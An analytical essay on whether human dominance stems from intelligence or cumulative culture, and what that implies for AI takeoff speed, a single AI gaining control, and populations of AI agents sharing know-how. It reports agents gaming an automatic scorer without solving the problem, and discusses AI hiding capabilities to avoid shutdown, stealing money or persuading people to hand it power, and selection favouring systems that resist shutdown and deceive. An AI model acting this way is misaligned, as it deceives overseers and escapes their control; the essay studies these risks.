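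Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* that Pope's own exceptions look a lot like culture. He compares AI systems that improve AI training to people working out how to teach other people, and AI systems that gather new data to people preparing lessons for their children. He thinks progress could become orders of magnitude faster if many copies of a human-level AI researcher worked at computer speed.

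He also argues that the human case must count as some evidence. If humans had needed millions of years of steady progress to build a civilisation, people would surely be more confident that AI progress will be gradual. Since it happened quickly, they should be at least a little less confident.

Pope replied that the human jump is strong evidence only if it would have been very unlikely in a world where growing intelligence doesn't generally lead to jumps. Pope thinks the jump was almost certain either way, because culture removed such a severe bottleneck.

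Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence, and Pope is right that it is weak evidence if his explanation of the jump is correct. Another invented example shows why. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that jumps are a general feature of growing intelligence. If they are, the human jump was 99% likely. If they aren't, it was still 90% likely because of the bottleneck. Observing the jump then raises the probability that jumps are a general feature from 20% to just under 22%. If humans had instead progressed gradually, it would have fallen to about 2%.

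Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, disputes that explanation. Animals already pass on information without genes in many ways, including teaching, imitation and changes to the environment their young grow up in. Monkeys have mirror neurons, which fire both when the animal performs an action and when it sees another perform it. If passing on more learning would have brought such an enormous gain, Kulveit would expect evolution to have used it sooner.

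Mirror neurons are a doubtful example, since monkeys have them and still imitate poorly. But the bees and chimpanzees that learned from others what they had failed to invent support Kulveit's general point, since they were worse at inventing techniques than at passing them on.

Kulveit suggests other possible causes. Culture may have started a second kind of evolution, in which ideas compete and change much faster than genes. Fire reduced the energy people needed for digestion, and symbolic language made communication more reliable. He also imagines a fantasy world in which repeating one exact string of 128 bits casts a spell that makes the speaker 50% fitter. For millions of years before anyone found the string, creatures in that world might already have had brains capable of passing it on. Their rise would look as sudden as ours, but an inability to pass on learning would not have been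 what delayed it.

If something like this happened to humans, AI could still have an undiscovered step ahead of it. Kulveit argues only that people understand the human transition too poorly to rule out a repeat. Suppose Pope's explanation has only an even chance of being right, and that without the bottleneck a jump was 30% likely if jumps are not a general feature. The probability that jumps are a general feature then rises from 20% to about 29%, which is more than Pope allows but far from a confident prediction.

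AI may also not have fully escaped the bottleneck. Kulveit pointed out that GPT-4 didn't retain a new idea that someone had explained to it from one conversation to the next. Developers can save notes or use old conversations in training, so this loss is avoidable, unlike the loss when an animal dies. But the more a system works out after training, the more useful a good way of keeping that knowledge becomes.

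### Whether control would follow

AI could gain control without a sudden takeoff, since humans came to dominate other animals slowly. Premise 4 could therefore be correct about the outcome of AI progress even if Christiano's argument is entirely correct about its speed.

The speed of takeoff matters more for who would gain control. Alexander explains that a gradual takeoff would give people time to test systems slightly less capable than humans and to involve governments. Many companies and countries would have similar systems, so the outcome would depend largely on how they competed. In a sudden takeoff, whoever had the first such system might face no serious rival. It is therefore much easier to imagine one AI or its owner gaining a decisive strategic advantage if takeoff is sudden.

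Steady progress in ability can also have sudden effects. In another of Alexander's examples, an AI's effective IQ triples every year. The rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a minor paper about a benchmark, but the rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely. Yudkowsky gives two further reasons why gradual progress might not give people a useful warning. Regulations could keep moderately capable systems out of the economy, and a system that expected people to shut it down could hide how capable it was.

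The evidence about why humans rose quickly is a much weaker guide to whether AI would gain control over humans. When humans began to accumulate know-how, no other species could do so on a comparable scale. An AI would be competing with people who already have cumulative culture and may have other AI systems to help them, so human dominance over animals can't show how that contest would end.

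## What the comparison implies for a single AI system

Suppose a company builds one AI system that is somewhat more intelligent than any person. If humans dominate other animals because of their individual intelligence, that system might be able to outmatch humanity. But if human dominance comes from accumulated culture, the system is more like a gifted individual facing a civilisation. It might win an argument with anyone, but it would have far less know-how and equipment than everyone else put together.

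Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, contrast an individual's intelligence with "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. A new AI system could be more intelligent than anyone but have hardly any techne, and its danger would depend on how easily it could acquire more.

### Alice, Bob and the atomic bomb

Katja Grace's *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) gives the fullest argument that one clever system wouldn't achieve much on its own. She compares Alice, a genius living in the Stone Age, with Bob, an average person in twenty-first-century America. Alice might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while Bob can order drinks, furniture and electronics from across the oceans. Much of what Bob has came from the intelligence of Alice and the people who lived between them, not from his own.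 Bob also benefits from better coordination, since he has banks and instant messaging, while Alice might occasionally attend a meeting of several tribes.

Grace infers that an AI with a human's intelligence and nothing else would do little better than Alice. To do as well as a modern genius, it would also need what society gives that genius. Part of this is information, and the rest is how other people treat them, since a person's power depends heavily on whether anyone employs them, pays them, listens to them or elects them president.

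Even with all of that, Grace doesn't think one system could outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of John von Neumann, a mathematician famous for his intelligence. She thinks that anyone who expects a slightly superhuman AI to make even better weapons by itself is wrong by a factor of about a hundred thousand.

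If the Manhattan Project took 100,000 people three years, a system that did the work of a hundred people would need 3,000 years. But this estimate treats all labour as alike, when most of the workers built or ran the plants that made uranium and plutonium, and far fewer designed the bombs. A very capable AI might have replaced many of the designers, but it would still have needed the plants.

Grace also allows an exception for problems that depend on the best individual rather than the amount of labour. Suppose the best mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 but not 10. Then all mathematicians working together can't solve a 10 either, so an AI that could would surpass the whole profession despite being only slightly better than its best member.

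She argues that in most other fields, someone twice as clever as everyone else gets a larger share of the technology everyone uses, not technology that is twice as good. An AI would therefore usually gain more by selling its work than by accumulating private know-how, just as households take jobs instead of trying to build their own civilisations. But an AI probably wouldn't receive wages, because it would work without them. Its owners would get the money, and the AI would gain only whatever influence it could slip into its work, for example by writing an advertisement that also served its own goals.

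This part of the argument depends on people keeping control of what they grant. Cortés and Pizarro had no rights in the empires they entered, but they gained power by finding allies and taking hostages. An AI could also steal money or persuade people to act for it. Grace recognises that AIs without property or votes might still talk people into handing them power.

Her best guess, however, is that AI systems will easily beat humans at absorbing what humanity knows and at coordinating with one another. If so, they might be in an even stronger position than the intelligence reading suggests, and the mistake about why humans are powerful might matter little to the outcome. Her argument is therefore less reassuring about AI in general than about a single system that lacks access to what people have built.

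### Chollet and Yudkowsky

François Chollet had made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. In an intelligence explosion, each AI designs a better one until the latest is far beyond human ability. Chollet objected that most human intelligence is in civilisation rather than in individual brains, and wrote that "our brains are modules in a cognitive system much larger than ourselves".

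Chollet argued that a clever human who grew up alone in the jungle would be no more than a hairless ape. He thought an AI with a superhuman brain and a human body would probably achieve no more in the modern world than a clever person does, since otherwise people with exceptionally high IQs would already have exceptional power. He also argued that no individual can build an AI more intelligent than people, because doing so takes billions of brains working over many generations. He concluded that no single AI could build one more intelligent than itself either.

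Yudkowsky answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.) He objected that the cleverest people are a poor guide to what an AI could do, because no person has a brain a hundred times larger than average or thinks ten thousand times faster. The fact that the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets doesn't show that humans can't reach the Moon.

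His best example is Go. Players have built up a large stock of know-how about the game over more than two thousand years. Even the most talented person would lose to a professional if the newcomer had to work out the strategy alone. The first version of AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned partly from records of human games. AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in 2017, started with only the rules.

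AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. For each move, the program searched through possible continuations, using a neural network to suggest promising moves and estimate who was winning. After the games, DeepMind's software adjusted the network so that its suggestions came closer to the moves the search had chosen, and its estimates closer to the actual results. The improved network made the next search stronger. In three days the program played about 4.9 million games, rediscovering many standard human openings and later replacing some of them with its own. It then won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

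This refutes the claim that no single system can surpass a civilisation's accumulated knowledge. Yudkowsky asks why another system couldn't do the same for scientific reasoning, which humanity also taught itself.

AlphaGo Zero still went through a long process of accumulation, but did so very quickly. It played about 19 games a second, and a person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play as many games as it did in training. Each version of the network built on the one before, much as each generation of human players had built on the last.

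Yudkowsky's other example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who discussed their moves in an online forum with help from four chess masters. He takes this as evidence that human brains combine inefficiently because speech is slow. But a crowd can't split a chess move into separate tasks the way the Manhattan Project split up its work. Kasparov had also learned from trainers and from records of other people's games, so his skill was partly a product of human culture.

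### Rediscovering what people know

Go was ideal for this kind of learning because a computer can simulate the game perfectly and always determine who won. Nobody has a simulator like that for new drugs or alloys, so even a brilliant system would have to run experiments and wait for results.

If a share *s* of a project's time goes on waiting and other steps that faster thinking can't shorten, an AI that thinks *k* times as fast as people finishes the project 1/(*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*) times as fast. The table uses *k* = 1,000.

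| Share of time spent waiting for experiments | How many times faster the project goes |
|---|---|
| 2% | 48 |
| 10% | 9.9 |
| 50% | 2.0 |
| 90% | 1.1 |

Yudkowsky's guess is close to the top row. He suggested that if AI researchers' brains ran 1,000 times as fast, AI research might go only 50 times as fast. That seems possible for work done entirely on computers. But a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years will still take five years, even if a faster mind can design it better.

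He would reply that intelligent agents look for ways around such delays. They can choose more informative experiments, or smaller ones that finish sooner. He also imagines an AI that learns to design proteins, uses them to build its own biological machinery, and no longer needs most of the human economy.

The history of protein research gives this idea only partial support. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold made a major advance in predicting the shapes of proteins, a problem biologists had worked on for decades. But the time it saved depended on earlier, slower work, because it learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had already determined by experiment and recorded.

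### Inheriting it from text

Language models get a similar inheritance from the human writing they train on, which puts them in a far better position than Alice. But a lot of what people know has never been written down.

Grace gives the example of a factory, whose owner benefits from everything its builders worked out, even if neither the owner nor anyone on the internet could explain it all. Philosophers and sociologists use the term "tacit knowledge" for what people can do but can't fully put into words. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. He found that the ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and that none had succeeded using only published papers.

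Sometimes even the people doing the work don't know what makes it succeed. In the 2000s American engineers tried to restart production of Fogbank, a secret material used in some nuclear warheads, and struggled to make it properly. They eventually found that the original process had relied on an impurity that its makers hadn't known was important. Nobody had written this down, so the engineers couldn't have learned it by reading.

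An example from mathematics gives a rough measure of how much extra work a gap in inherited know-how can create. An OpenAI model solved a famous problem of Paul Erdős's about distances between points with an 18-page proof. A later project translated the proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the translation ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cited a deep result that was missing from Lean's library. The translators had to derive that result from first principles.

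Text also can't supply equipment or institutions. A system might know how to make computer chips without having a chip factory, or know contract law without being able to sign a contract that a court would enforce. Grace thinks AI systems could probably get tacit knowledge in the same ways people do, if people gave them the same opportunities. They could watch experts, ask questions and practise with robots. This seems right, which would make the lack of tacit knowledge a temporary obstacle. But a system would need the cooperation of people who can run the machines until it could run them itself.

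### What single systems did in 2026

Mathematics should suit a lone AI better than almost any other field. It needs little equipment, most of its results are in print, and a computer can check a formal proof. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose problems whose solutions would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

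Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and up to 72 hours of working time. The models worked without human guidance or internet access but had an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems and the other models solved none. In further attempts, many with larger budgets, Astra raised its total to five. All the attempts cost over $220,000 in total.

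One of these problems dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18. In the set 1, 2, 4, 8, every selection of numbers has a different sum. Erdős conjectured that if a set of *n* whole numbers has this property, its largest member must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra disproved this by showing that the fraction can be as small as you like.

Results then improved very quickly. On 6 October OpenAI announced that agents running an unreleased model had solved at least 372 of the approximately 4,000 long-standing problems it had given them, or roughly 9%. The average solution took as much computing power as about three hours of reasoning with the company's public models, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) that the agents mostly worked from a single prompt. By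 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release.

Only 127 of the 372 solutions came with formal proofs, and OpenAI has withdrawn three of its manuscripts. It also hasn't disclosed which problems its agents failed to solve. But even if many of the unchecked proofs turned out to be wrong, the rest would fit Grace's exception for the hardest problems, because one model solved problems that generations of mathematicians had failed to solve.

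Unlike AlphaGo Zero, the model didn't start from nothing. Bloom's comments on an earlier case suggest how much such systems rely on other people's work. According to reports from July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra used 64 subagents to prove a conjecture about networks that was about 50 years old. Bloom called the proof short and elementary, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem* reports that he traced its core ideas back to at least 1983. He suspected that people had tried the obvious approach and given up, whereas the AI kept trying small variations. This supports Grace's guess that AI would be unusually good at using what humanity already knows. The October results may contain more original ideas, but mathematicians will need years to study them.

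Proving a theorem also isn't the same as having power over the world. In November OpenAI claimed to have found the exact theoretical limit on how fast computers can multiply large matrices, an operation that AI systems perform constantly. The result built on one from its October release. But as Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че е решена десетилетна математическа загадка за умножението на матрици* notes, the new result concerns an idealised count of operations and doesn't make any existing chip faster. Other mathematicians still have to check it.

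### Research without a set question

Researchers have to decide what to ask and recognise when an approach has failed, and a list of problems doesn't test these abilities. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested them using the central questions of two unpublished papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments and full access to the internet. The researchers who wrote the original paper then reviewed the agent's paper as if for the conference.

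The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors clearly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

The agents also had plenty of criticism to work with. AI reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds of revision, and they found many of the faults that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They may have lacked the tacit sense of what counts as good research, which students pick up from their supervisors, but that can't be the whole explanation, since they failed to use criticism that they had in writing.

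Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. A second test on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results. Kirgis and colleagues didn't test Astra or the model behind the October proofs, so it's unclear from their study whether newer systems have the same weaknesses. But the study shows that a system can be excellent at the technical parts of research and still make poor decisions about its direction. An AI trying to gain power by itself would have to make many such decisions without anyone to tell it the right question.

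### Could one project outrun the rest?

Hanson doubts that one AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else, even if its system were excellent at research. In a 2008 debate with Yudkowsky on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, he argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements by many people, and that these improvements usually spread because companies sell their products, employees change jobs and competitors copy what works. A project that kept its improvements secret would also lose the benefits of trading with everyone else.

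Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to make better tools. In principle, it could keep improving until it was more productive than the rest of the world combined. But Hanson argued that it couldn't get far alone, because tools usually depend on advances in many other industries. He compared it to the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, who in the 1960s built computer tools partly to help his team build better ones. The team invented the computer mouse but never pulled far ahead of the rest of the industry. Yudkowsky replied that earlier inventors couldn't redesign their own brains, whereas an AI might be able to improve itself.

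Their disagreement depends partly on how fast the leader improves compared with how fast others can copy it. Suppose competitors are always six months behind. A leader whose abilities double every year will be about 1.4 times as capable as its competitors, while one whose abilities double every month will be 64 times as capable. So even if Hanson is right that every improvement leaks to competitors, the leader could still have an enormous advantage for six months.

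Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI leads in mathematics have been short. After two people got GPT-5.4 Pro to solve an open problem in March, Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reported that models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic could all solve it at least some of the time. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, then unreleased, had solved ten major problems. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable soon reproduced at least one of the results, according to thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. This was easier than solving the problem first, because an AI was already known to be able to solve it. With equal budgets, only Astra solved any of Bloom's 68 problems, so its lead was real, though not large enough to leave every competitor helpless.

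### People with AI tools

A single AI would face people who have tools as well as their own brains. Grace points out that "human level" keeps rising as people get better tools. An AI artist might work much faster than a human artist of 2015, but hardly faster than one using an image generator in late 2022. If people always have tools about as capable as the most advanced AI, an AI may never have an overwhelming advantage over them.

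People used AI this way in 2026. Edgar Dobriban, a statistician at the University of Pennsylvania, took about 90 minutes to disprove a conjecture about a common method for limiting false positives, using GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (The Decoder, *GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly disproves a 30-year-old statistics conjecture in 90 minutes*). The historian Mark Humphries used a later version of Astra to identify the likely author of an unsigned sketchbook from 1808, then confirmed the match by comparing handwriting and travel descriptions. IO+'s *Three major breakthroughs that AI helped make possible* (2026) also covers a less certain case, a physicist's paper on quantum gravity written with extensive help from Astra. One critic called the paper a publicity stunt.

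A commenter on Grace's essay objects that if AI is better than people, then a pair of AIs will beat a person working with an AI. The October proofs support this somewhat, since a person who only supplies the prompt adds little to the mathematics. But someone who adds nothing to a proof can still use it. Grace expected AI systems' work to go mostly to society rather than into a private stock, and so far much of it has. Quanta Magazine reports that within days of one AI proof, related techniques had solved other important problems. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI asked outside experts to write explanations of its later results and said it would claim no academic credit for them.

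This depends on companies choosing to publish what their AIs discover, and on people being able to understand it. In September, 28 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned in a letter that AI companies were treating open problems as tests for their models without producing new understanding. More than 8,000 other mathematicians have since signed it. If people have to rely on one AI to tell them what another has discovered, publishing the discovery protects them less than Grace's comparison suggests.

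The comparison also assumes that the tools do what their users want. Someone who asks an AI system for help against another AI is in a strong position if the first system does what they want, but may have no useful tool if it is a copy of the one they are worried about.

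## What the comparison implies for a population of AI systems

If humans dominate other animals because of culture, a single clever AI is badly placed to compete with humanity, but many AI systems that learn from one another might do much better. They could build up know-how that none of them could have worked out alone, as human societies did. Even systems slightly less intelligent than people could outdo humanity if they shared what they learned much better than people do. If human dominance comes from intelligence instead, the number of AI systems matters less.

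In the theory of the collective brain, innovation depends on a large population, accurate copying and varied ideas. AI systems have obvious advantages in the first two, but their ideas may differ much less than people's do.

### Copying, memory and speed

Tacit knowledge, which people can't put into words, makes human crafts hard to pass on. A colleague learning from a surgeon with fifteen years of training has to spend years watching and practising, and will still end up doing some things differently. An AI model stores what it learns in training as weights, a very long list of numbers that anyone with access can copy exactly. Every copy starts with all the skills of the original, including the tacit ones.

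Copying the weights doesn't pass on what a system learns after training. If one of a thousand copies finds out why a program keeps crashing, the other 999 won't have that information until they receive a message about it. Systems can leave notes for one another, save full records of their work or add tools to a shared library of code. Developers can also put the lessons into the weights by training the next version of a model on the records of all the copies, although this takes time and doesn't always work.

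| | People | AI systems | What limits AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing another skilled worker | About 20 years of upbringing and schooling | Copying a file | Computers to run the copy |
| Passing on recent experience | Talking, showing and writing | Notes, full records, shared code, retraining | How much a model can read and use at once |
| Speed of communication | About 150 words a minute in speech | Tens of times faster | Waiting for experiments and for people |
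| Number of close contacts | 100 to 200 | No fixed number | Picking out what is useful |

The estimates for upbringing and close contacts come from *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks. He thinks AI systems could form "superior collective intelligences". He argues that people struggle to act together in very large groups, whereas an AI could maintain thousands or even millions of complex relationships with other AIs. Having so many relationships would raise N in Henrich's skill-loss formula, where N is the number of individuals who can learn from one another.

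Hendrycks also points out that microprocessors run at least a million times as fast as neurons. An AI that thought a million times as fast as a person would have the equivalent of 11 days to prepare for every second of a negotiation. But processor speed is a poor guide to how fast an AI thinks, because a language model performs an enormous number of calculations for each word it writes. Today's models write tens of times faster than people talk, which is still a big advantage when thousands of them are exchanging findings.

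### Henrich's formula without copying loss

In Henrich's formula, average skill changes by −α + β(0.577 + ln N) per generation, where N is the number of learners. If AI systems copy one another perfectly, the copying loss α is zero, and the number of learners needed to keep a skill falls to about 0.56. Since this is less than one, as long as its files were preserved, a population of AI systems could shrink to a single member without losing skills the way Tasmanians lost bone tools.

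Perfect copying also removes the lucky mistakes that supply some of the variation among people. Improvements must then come from deliberate attempts to do better, so β here measures how much the results of those attempts vary. The table assumes that β is 1 and that every system adopts the best result at the end of each round.

| AI systems | Different attempts per round | Gain in skill per round |
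|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 5.2 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.6 |

This is only an illustration, because nobody has measured β for AI systems and real attempts would be neither completely independent nor identical. But it shows how much copying losses slow human gains. With α at 7, a population of 1,000 people gains about 0.5 per generation, slightly less than one AI system gains per round. A hundred independent AI systems would gain as much per round as about 110,000 people would in a generation. If a round took a day, the AI systems would complete more than 9,000 rounds in one human generation of about 25 years.

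Once copying is perfect, the main limit on the gain is how much the attempts vary. If 10,000 copies of one model all try the same thing, they gain no more than one copy would. Even with independent attempts, going from 100 systems to 10,000 raises the gain from 5.2 to 9.8, while doubling β, the variation among attempts, raises it to 10.4 with the original 100. A developer would then gain more by making its systems' attempts twice as varied than by running a hundred times as many systems.

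The formula also assumes that everyone can tell which attempt was best. *The Ratchet Effect in Silico* (2025) describes a way to build cumulative culture among language models, and its requirements include a steady supply of new ideas, accurate retention, and selection against error. Without selection, a population that copies perfectly will also copy its mistakes. Selection is easy in Go but much harder in open-ended research, as Kirgis and colleagues' tests of AI agents showed.

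### What gets lost in a note

Whether α is zero depends on what AI systems pass to one another. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much is lost when AI agents leave written notes for their successors. The agents played in 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules. In one world they saw two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and had to discover that two of the lamps showed how to set the dials. One model that Liu used to check the worlds reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts without help, but in 96% with a 300-character statement of the rules.

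Liu compared a single agent that played a world eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once. Each agent in the chain left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. All six models tested learned less in the chain. For four of them, the eighth agent did only about as well as the single agent on its fourth attempt, and the gap was larger for the other two. Depending on the model, the chain lost between 19% and 48% of what the single agent learned.

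Most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous one, because an observation that made no sense to one agent never reached a later agent that could have understood it. On the worlds where the two strongest models lost most, letting the agent writing the notes consult the full record recovered 70% and 82% of the loss. The notes were no longer than before, so their length mattered less. Changing from one agent to another did not cause the loss, since a new agent that Liu gave the complete record of earlier games did as well as the agent that had played them itself.

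So α can be close to zero when agents pass on full records, but not when they pass on summaries of summaries. People can seldom pass on full records, since a bow-maker can't give her apprentice everything she has seen and felt in forty years. But people may write better notes than the agents do. Liu cites a 2021 experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of people playing unfamiliar video games learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because Liu changed the layout between games, so an agent couldn't just tell the next one which route to take.

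Full records also become unmanageable in a large population. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were running at once. If each wrote 10,000 words a day, they would produce 300 million words a day, far more than any current model can read at one time. The agents would have to summarise or search the records, and either could leave out a detail that later matters. Liu's result suggests keeping the originals so that agents can return to them when they write a new summary.

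### Does know-how build up among AI agents?

In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, all but one of them at Google DeepMind, argued that groups of interacting agents might eventually produce "compounding innovation", in which every new behaviour gives the other agents something new to learn from. But they wrote that the multi-agent algorithms of the time still failed to do this. In their view, copying isn't enough, because an agent can only copy behaviour that another agent already has.

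Some of the best evidence since then comes from agents that rewrite their own software. An agent here is a language model plus the tools and procedures it uses to do a job, such as fixing bugs. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of improving such agents over many rounds. In one, each agent learned only from its own history. In the other, two parent agents pooled their records, including their failures and code changes, and each used the pool to produce a successor.

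Both methods produced about the same number of agents. The best agent from the sharing method solved 71.0% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming tasks, compared with 56.7% for the best from the isolated method. On Polyglot, which tests several programming languages, the scores were 88.3% and 68.3%.

To explain the difference, Weng and colleagues identified nine important tools. The best sharing agent had eight of them, and the best isolated agent had five. Other isolated agents had worked on the four missing tools, but they were on different branches of the family tree, so the best isolated agent never got them. This is very close to the culture reading's account of people, since the two groups used the same language models on the same schedule and the group that shared ended up with better technology.

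Accumulation was easier in this experiment because software could score every agent and select the best. The experiment also ran for no more than 30 rounds of sharing. On SWE-bench Verified, the result was about level with the best human-designed agent that Weng and colleagues used for comparison, so the experiment doesn't show that agents can keep building on one another's work after they pass what people have achieved.

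*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, describes a less directed experiment. It began with 20 agents on a grid where food was scarce. They could talk, reproduce, share or steal energy, and leave written artefacts for others to find. None lived longer than 100 time steps. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals to work together, then to a formal protocol for sharing energy and a detailed plan that incorporated other agents' maps of the food.

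Agents that could see existing artefacts made an average of 5.31 each, compared with 3.29 when artefacts were hidden. The researchers take this as evidence that agents build on earlier work. But populations that couldn't see artefacts lasted longer, averaging about 2,250 time steps compared with 1,670. Human know-how helped people survive, but these artefacts don't seem to have done the same for the agents. When the researchers encouraged creativity, agents made 9.62 artefacts each and their populations died out after about 108 steps. The agents ran on a fairly small model, so agents using a stronger model might have written more useful artefacts.

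Agents can also pass on something that the recipient couldn't have invented. In *GlossoGen* (2026), strong language models developed new languages to communicate with one another. New agents could learn some of these languages, including agents on weaker models that couldn't construct such a language themselves. The bumblebees and chimpanzees in the 2024 studies also learned behaviors they couldn't invent, but humans had invented those behaviors, whereas in *GlossoGen* AI systems did both the inventing and the learning. The languages also varied, so selection could act on them, but the spread of a language is only the first step in accumulation.

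### Many copies, few ideas

Experiments on diversity mostly agree with what the formula implies about identical attempts. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents answered questions by voting or debating. Adding agents with the same model and instructions helped at first but soon made little difference. Two different agents could match or beat sixteen identical ones.

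Yang and colleagues explain this by counting independent lines of reasoning instead of agents. In their model, if each new line has a 30% chance of supplying a missing piece of evidence, two lines would leave up to about half of the original uncertainty, and ten would leave less than 3%. Sixteen agents that all reason in much the same way may amount to only one or two lines.

The improvement from diversity isn't always so large. In one test, Yang and colleagues varied only the personas they asked the agents to adopt. With sixteen agents voting on school mathematics problems, accuracy was 89.7% when they shared a persona and 92.1% when they had different ones. This probably isn't the best test of how much diversity matters, because questions with one correct answer leave less room for variety than research does. The models were also small by current standards.

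In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 the research problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it did as well as if it had learned from the correct answers. The agents worked separately but posted their findings to a shared forum and could download one another's code.

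Two of the human researchers had spent seven days adjusting four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. Wen and colleagues had given each agent a different direction to start from. Without such directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, progressed more slowly and ended with a lower score. So the agents could share and build on ideas by themselves, but they needed people to keep those ideas varied.

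The gap between 0.97 and 0.23 exaggerates how much better the agents were at research in general. They could submit as many answers as they liked to an automatic scorer, and they sometimes found ways to score well without solving the problem. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Anthropic's production systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Much of what the agents learned may have been useful only for the particular test they worked on.

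Human populations are diverse without anyone arranging it, because everyone has a different life. Copies of one model have the same training, and rival companies' models were trained on many of the same books and websites. Developers can add diversity with few resources by giving copies different tools, data and starting points, as Wen and colleagues did. They might also have to limit communication, since unlimited bandwidth has drawbacks as well as benefits for a population that is already inclined to agree. *TerraLingua* cites earlier research in which groups of language models innovated most when they were only partially connected, as groups of people did in Derex and Boyd's experiment.

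Shared blind spots weaken one of Hendrycks's arguments for superior AI collectives. He cites Condorcet's jury theorem, which shows that a large group voting on a yes-or-no question will usually be right if each member is right more often than not. But the theorem requires members to make mistakes independently, and a thousand copies of a model with the same blind spot will all give the same wrong answer.

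### Natural selection among AI systems

Hendrycks expects competition to make a population of AI systems dangerous as well as capable. He argues that natural selection applies to anything that meets three conditions:

- Individuals vary.
- Later versions resemble earlier ones.
- Some variants spread more than others.

AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, because companies build many different models, base new ones on old ones and keep the ones that sell. Hendrycks argues that natural selection tends to favour selfish behaviour, meaning behaviour that helps an individual spread at others' expense. For example, a system that is inconvenient to turn off will tend to outlast one that is easy to turn off, even if nobody intended this. He therefore thinks the most influential AI systems will tend to seek power and deceive people, and that companies that refuse to use such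 systems will lose to companies that do.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that humans dominate other species through intelligence, "in particular collective intelligence", and that AI may surpass it. They dispute the argument that natural selection would make AI systems selfish. They argue that the three conditions for natural selection are only a minimum, and that a process can meet them while differing greatly from evolution in the wild. Engineers plan their changes, make large leaps and choose what to keep. This is more like dog breeding than the evolution of wolves, and breeders have often selected for obedience.

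They also point out that AI developers borrow improvements from one another. Animals in the wild inherit mostly from their parents, so a useful trait gives one lineage an advantage over the others. When every lineage can adopt the trait, selection between lineages weakens. The strongest forms of both worries are therefore hard to combine, since the free sharing that would help an AI population accumulate know-how would also weaken natural selection among its members.

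Hendrycks's discussion of human culture suggests a possible answer. Ideas spread between people who aren't related, and some, such as Nazism, spread even though they harm the people who hold them. A habit that made AI systems more likely to copy it through a shared memory could likewise spread among them without benefiting any particular lineage. Domestication also works only if breeders can recognise the trait they want. Breeders can easily see whether a dog bites, but Hendrycks notes that developers may select AI systems that merely appear useful and truthful.

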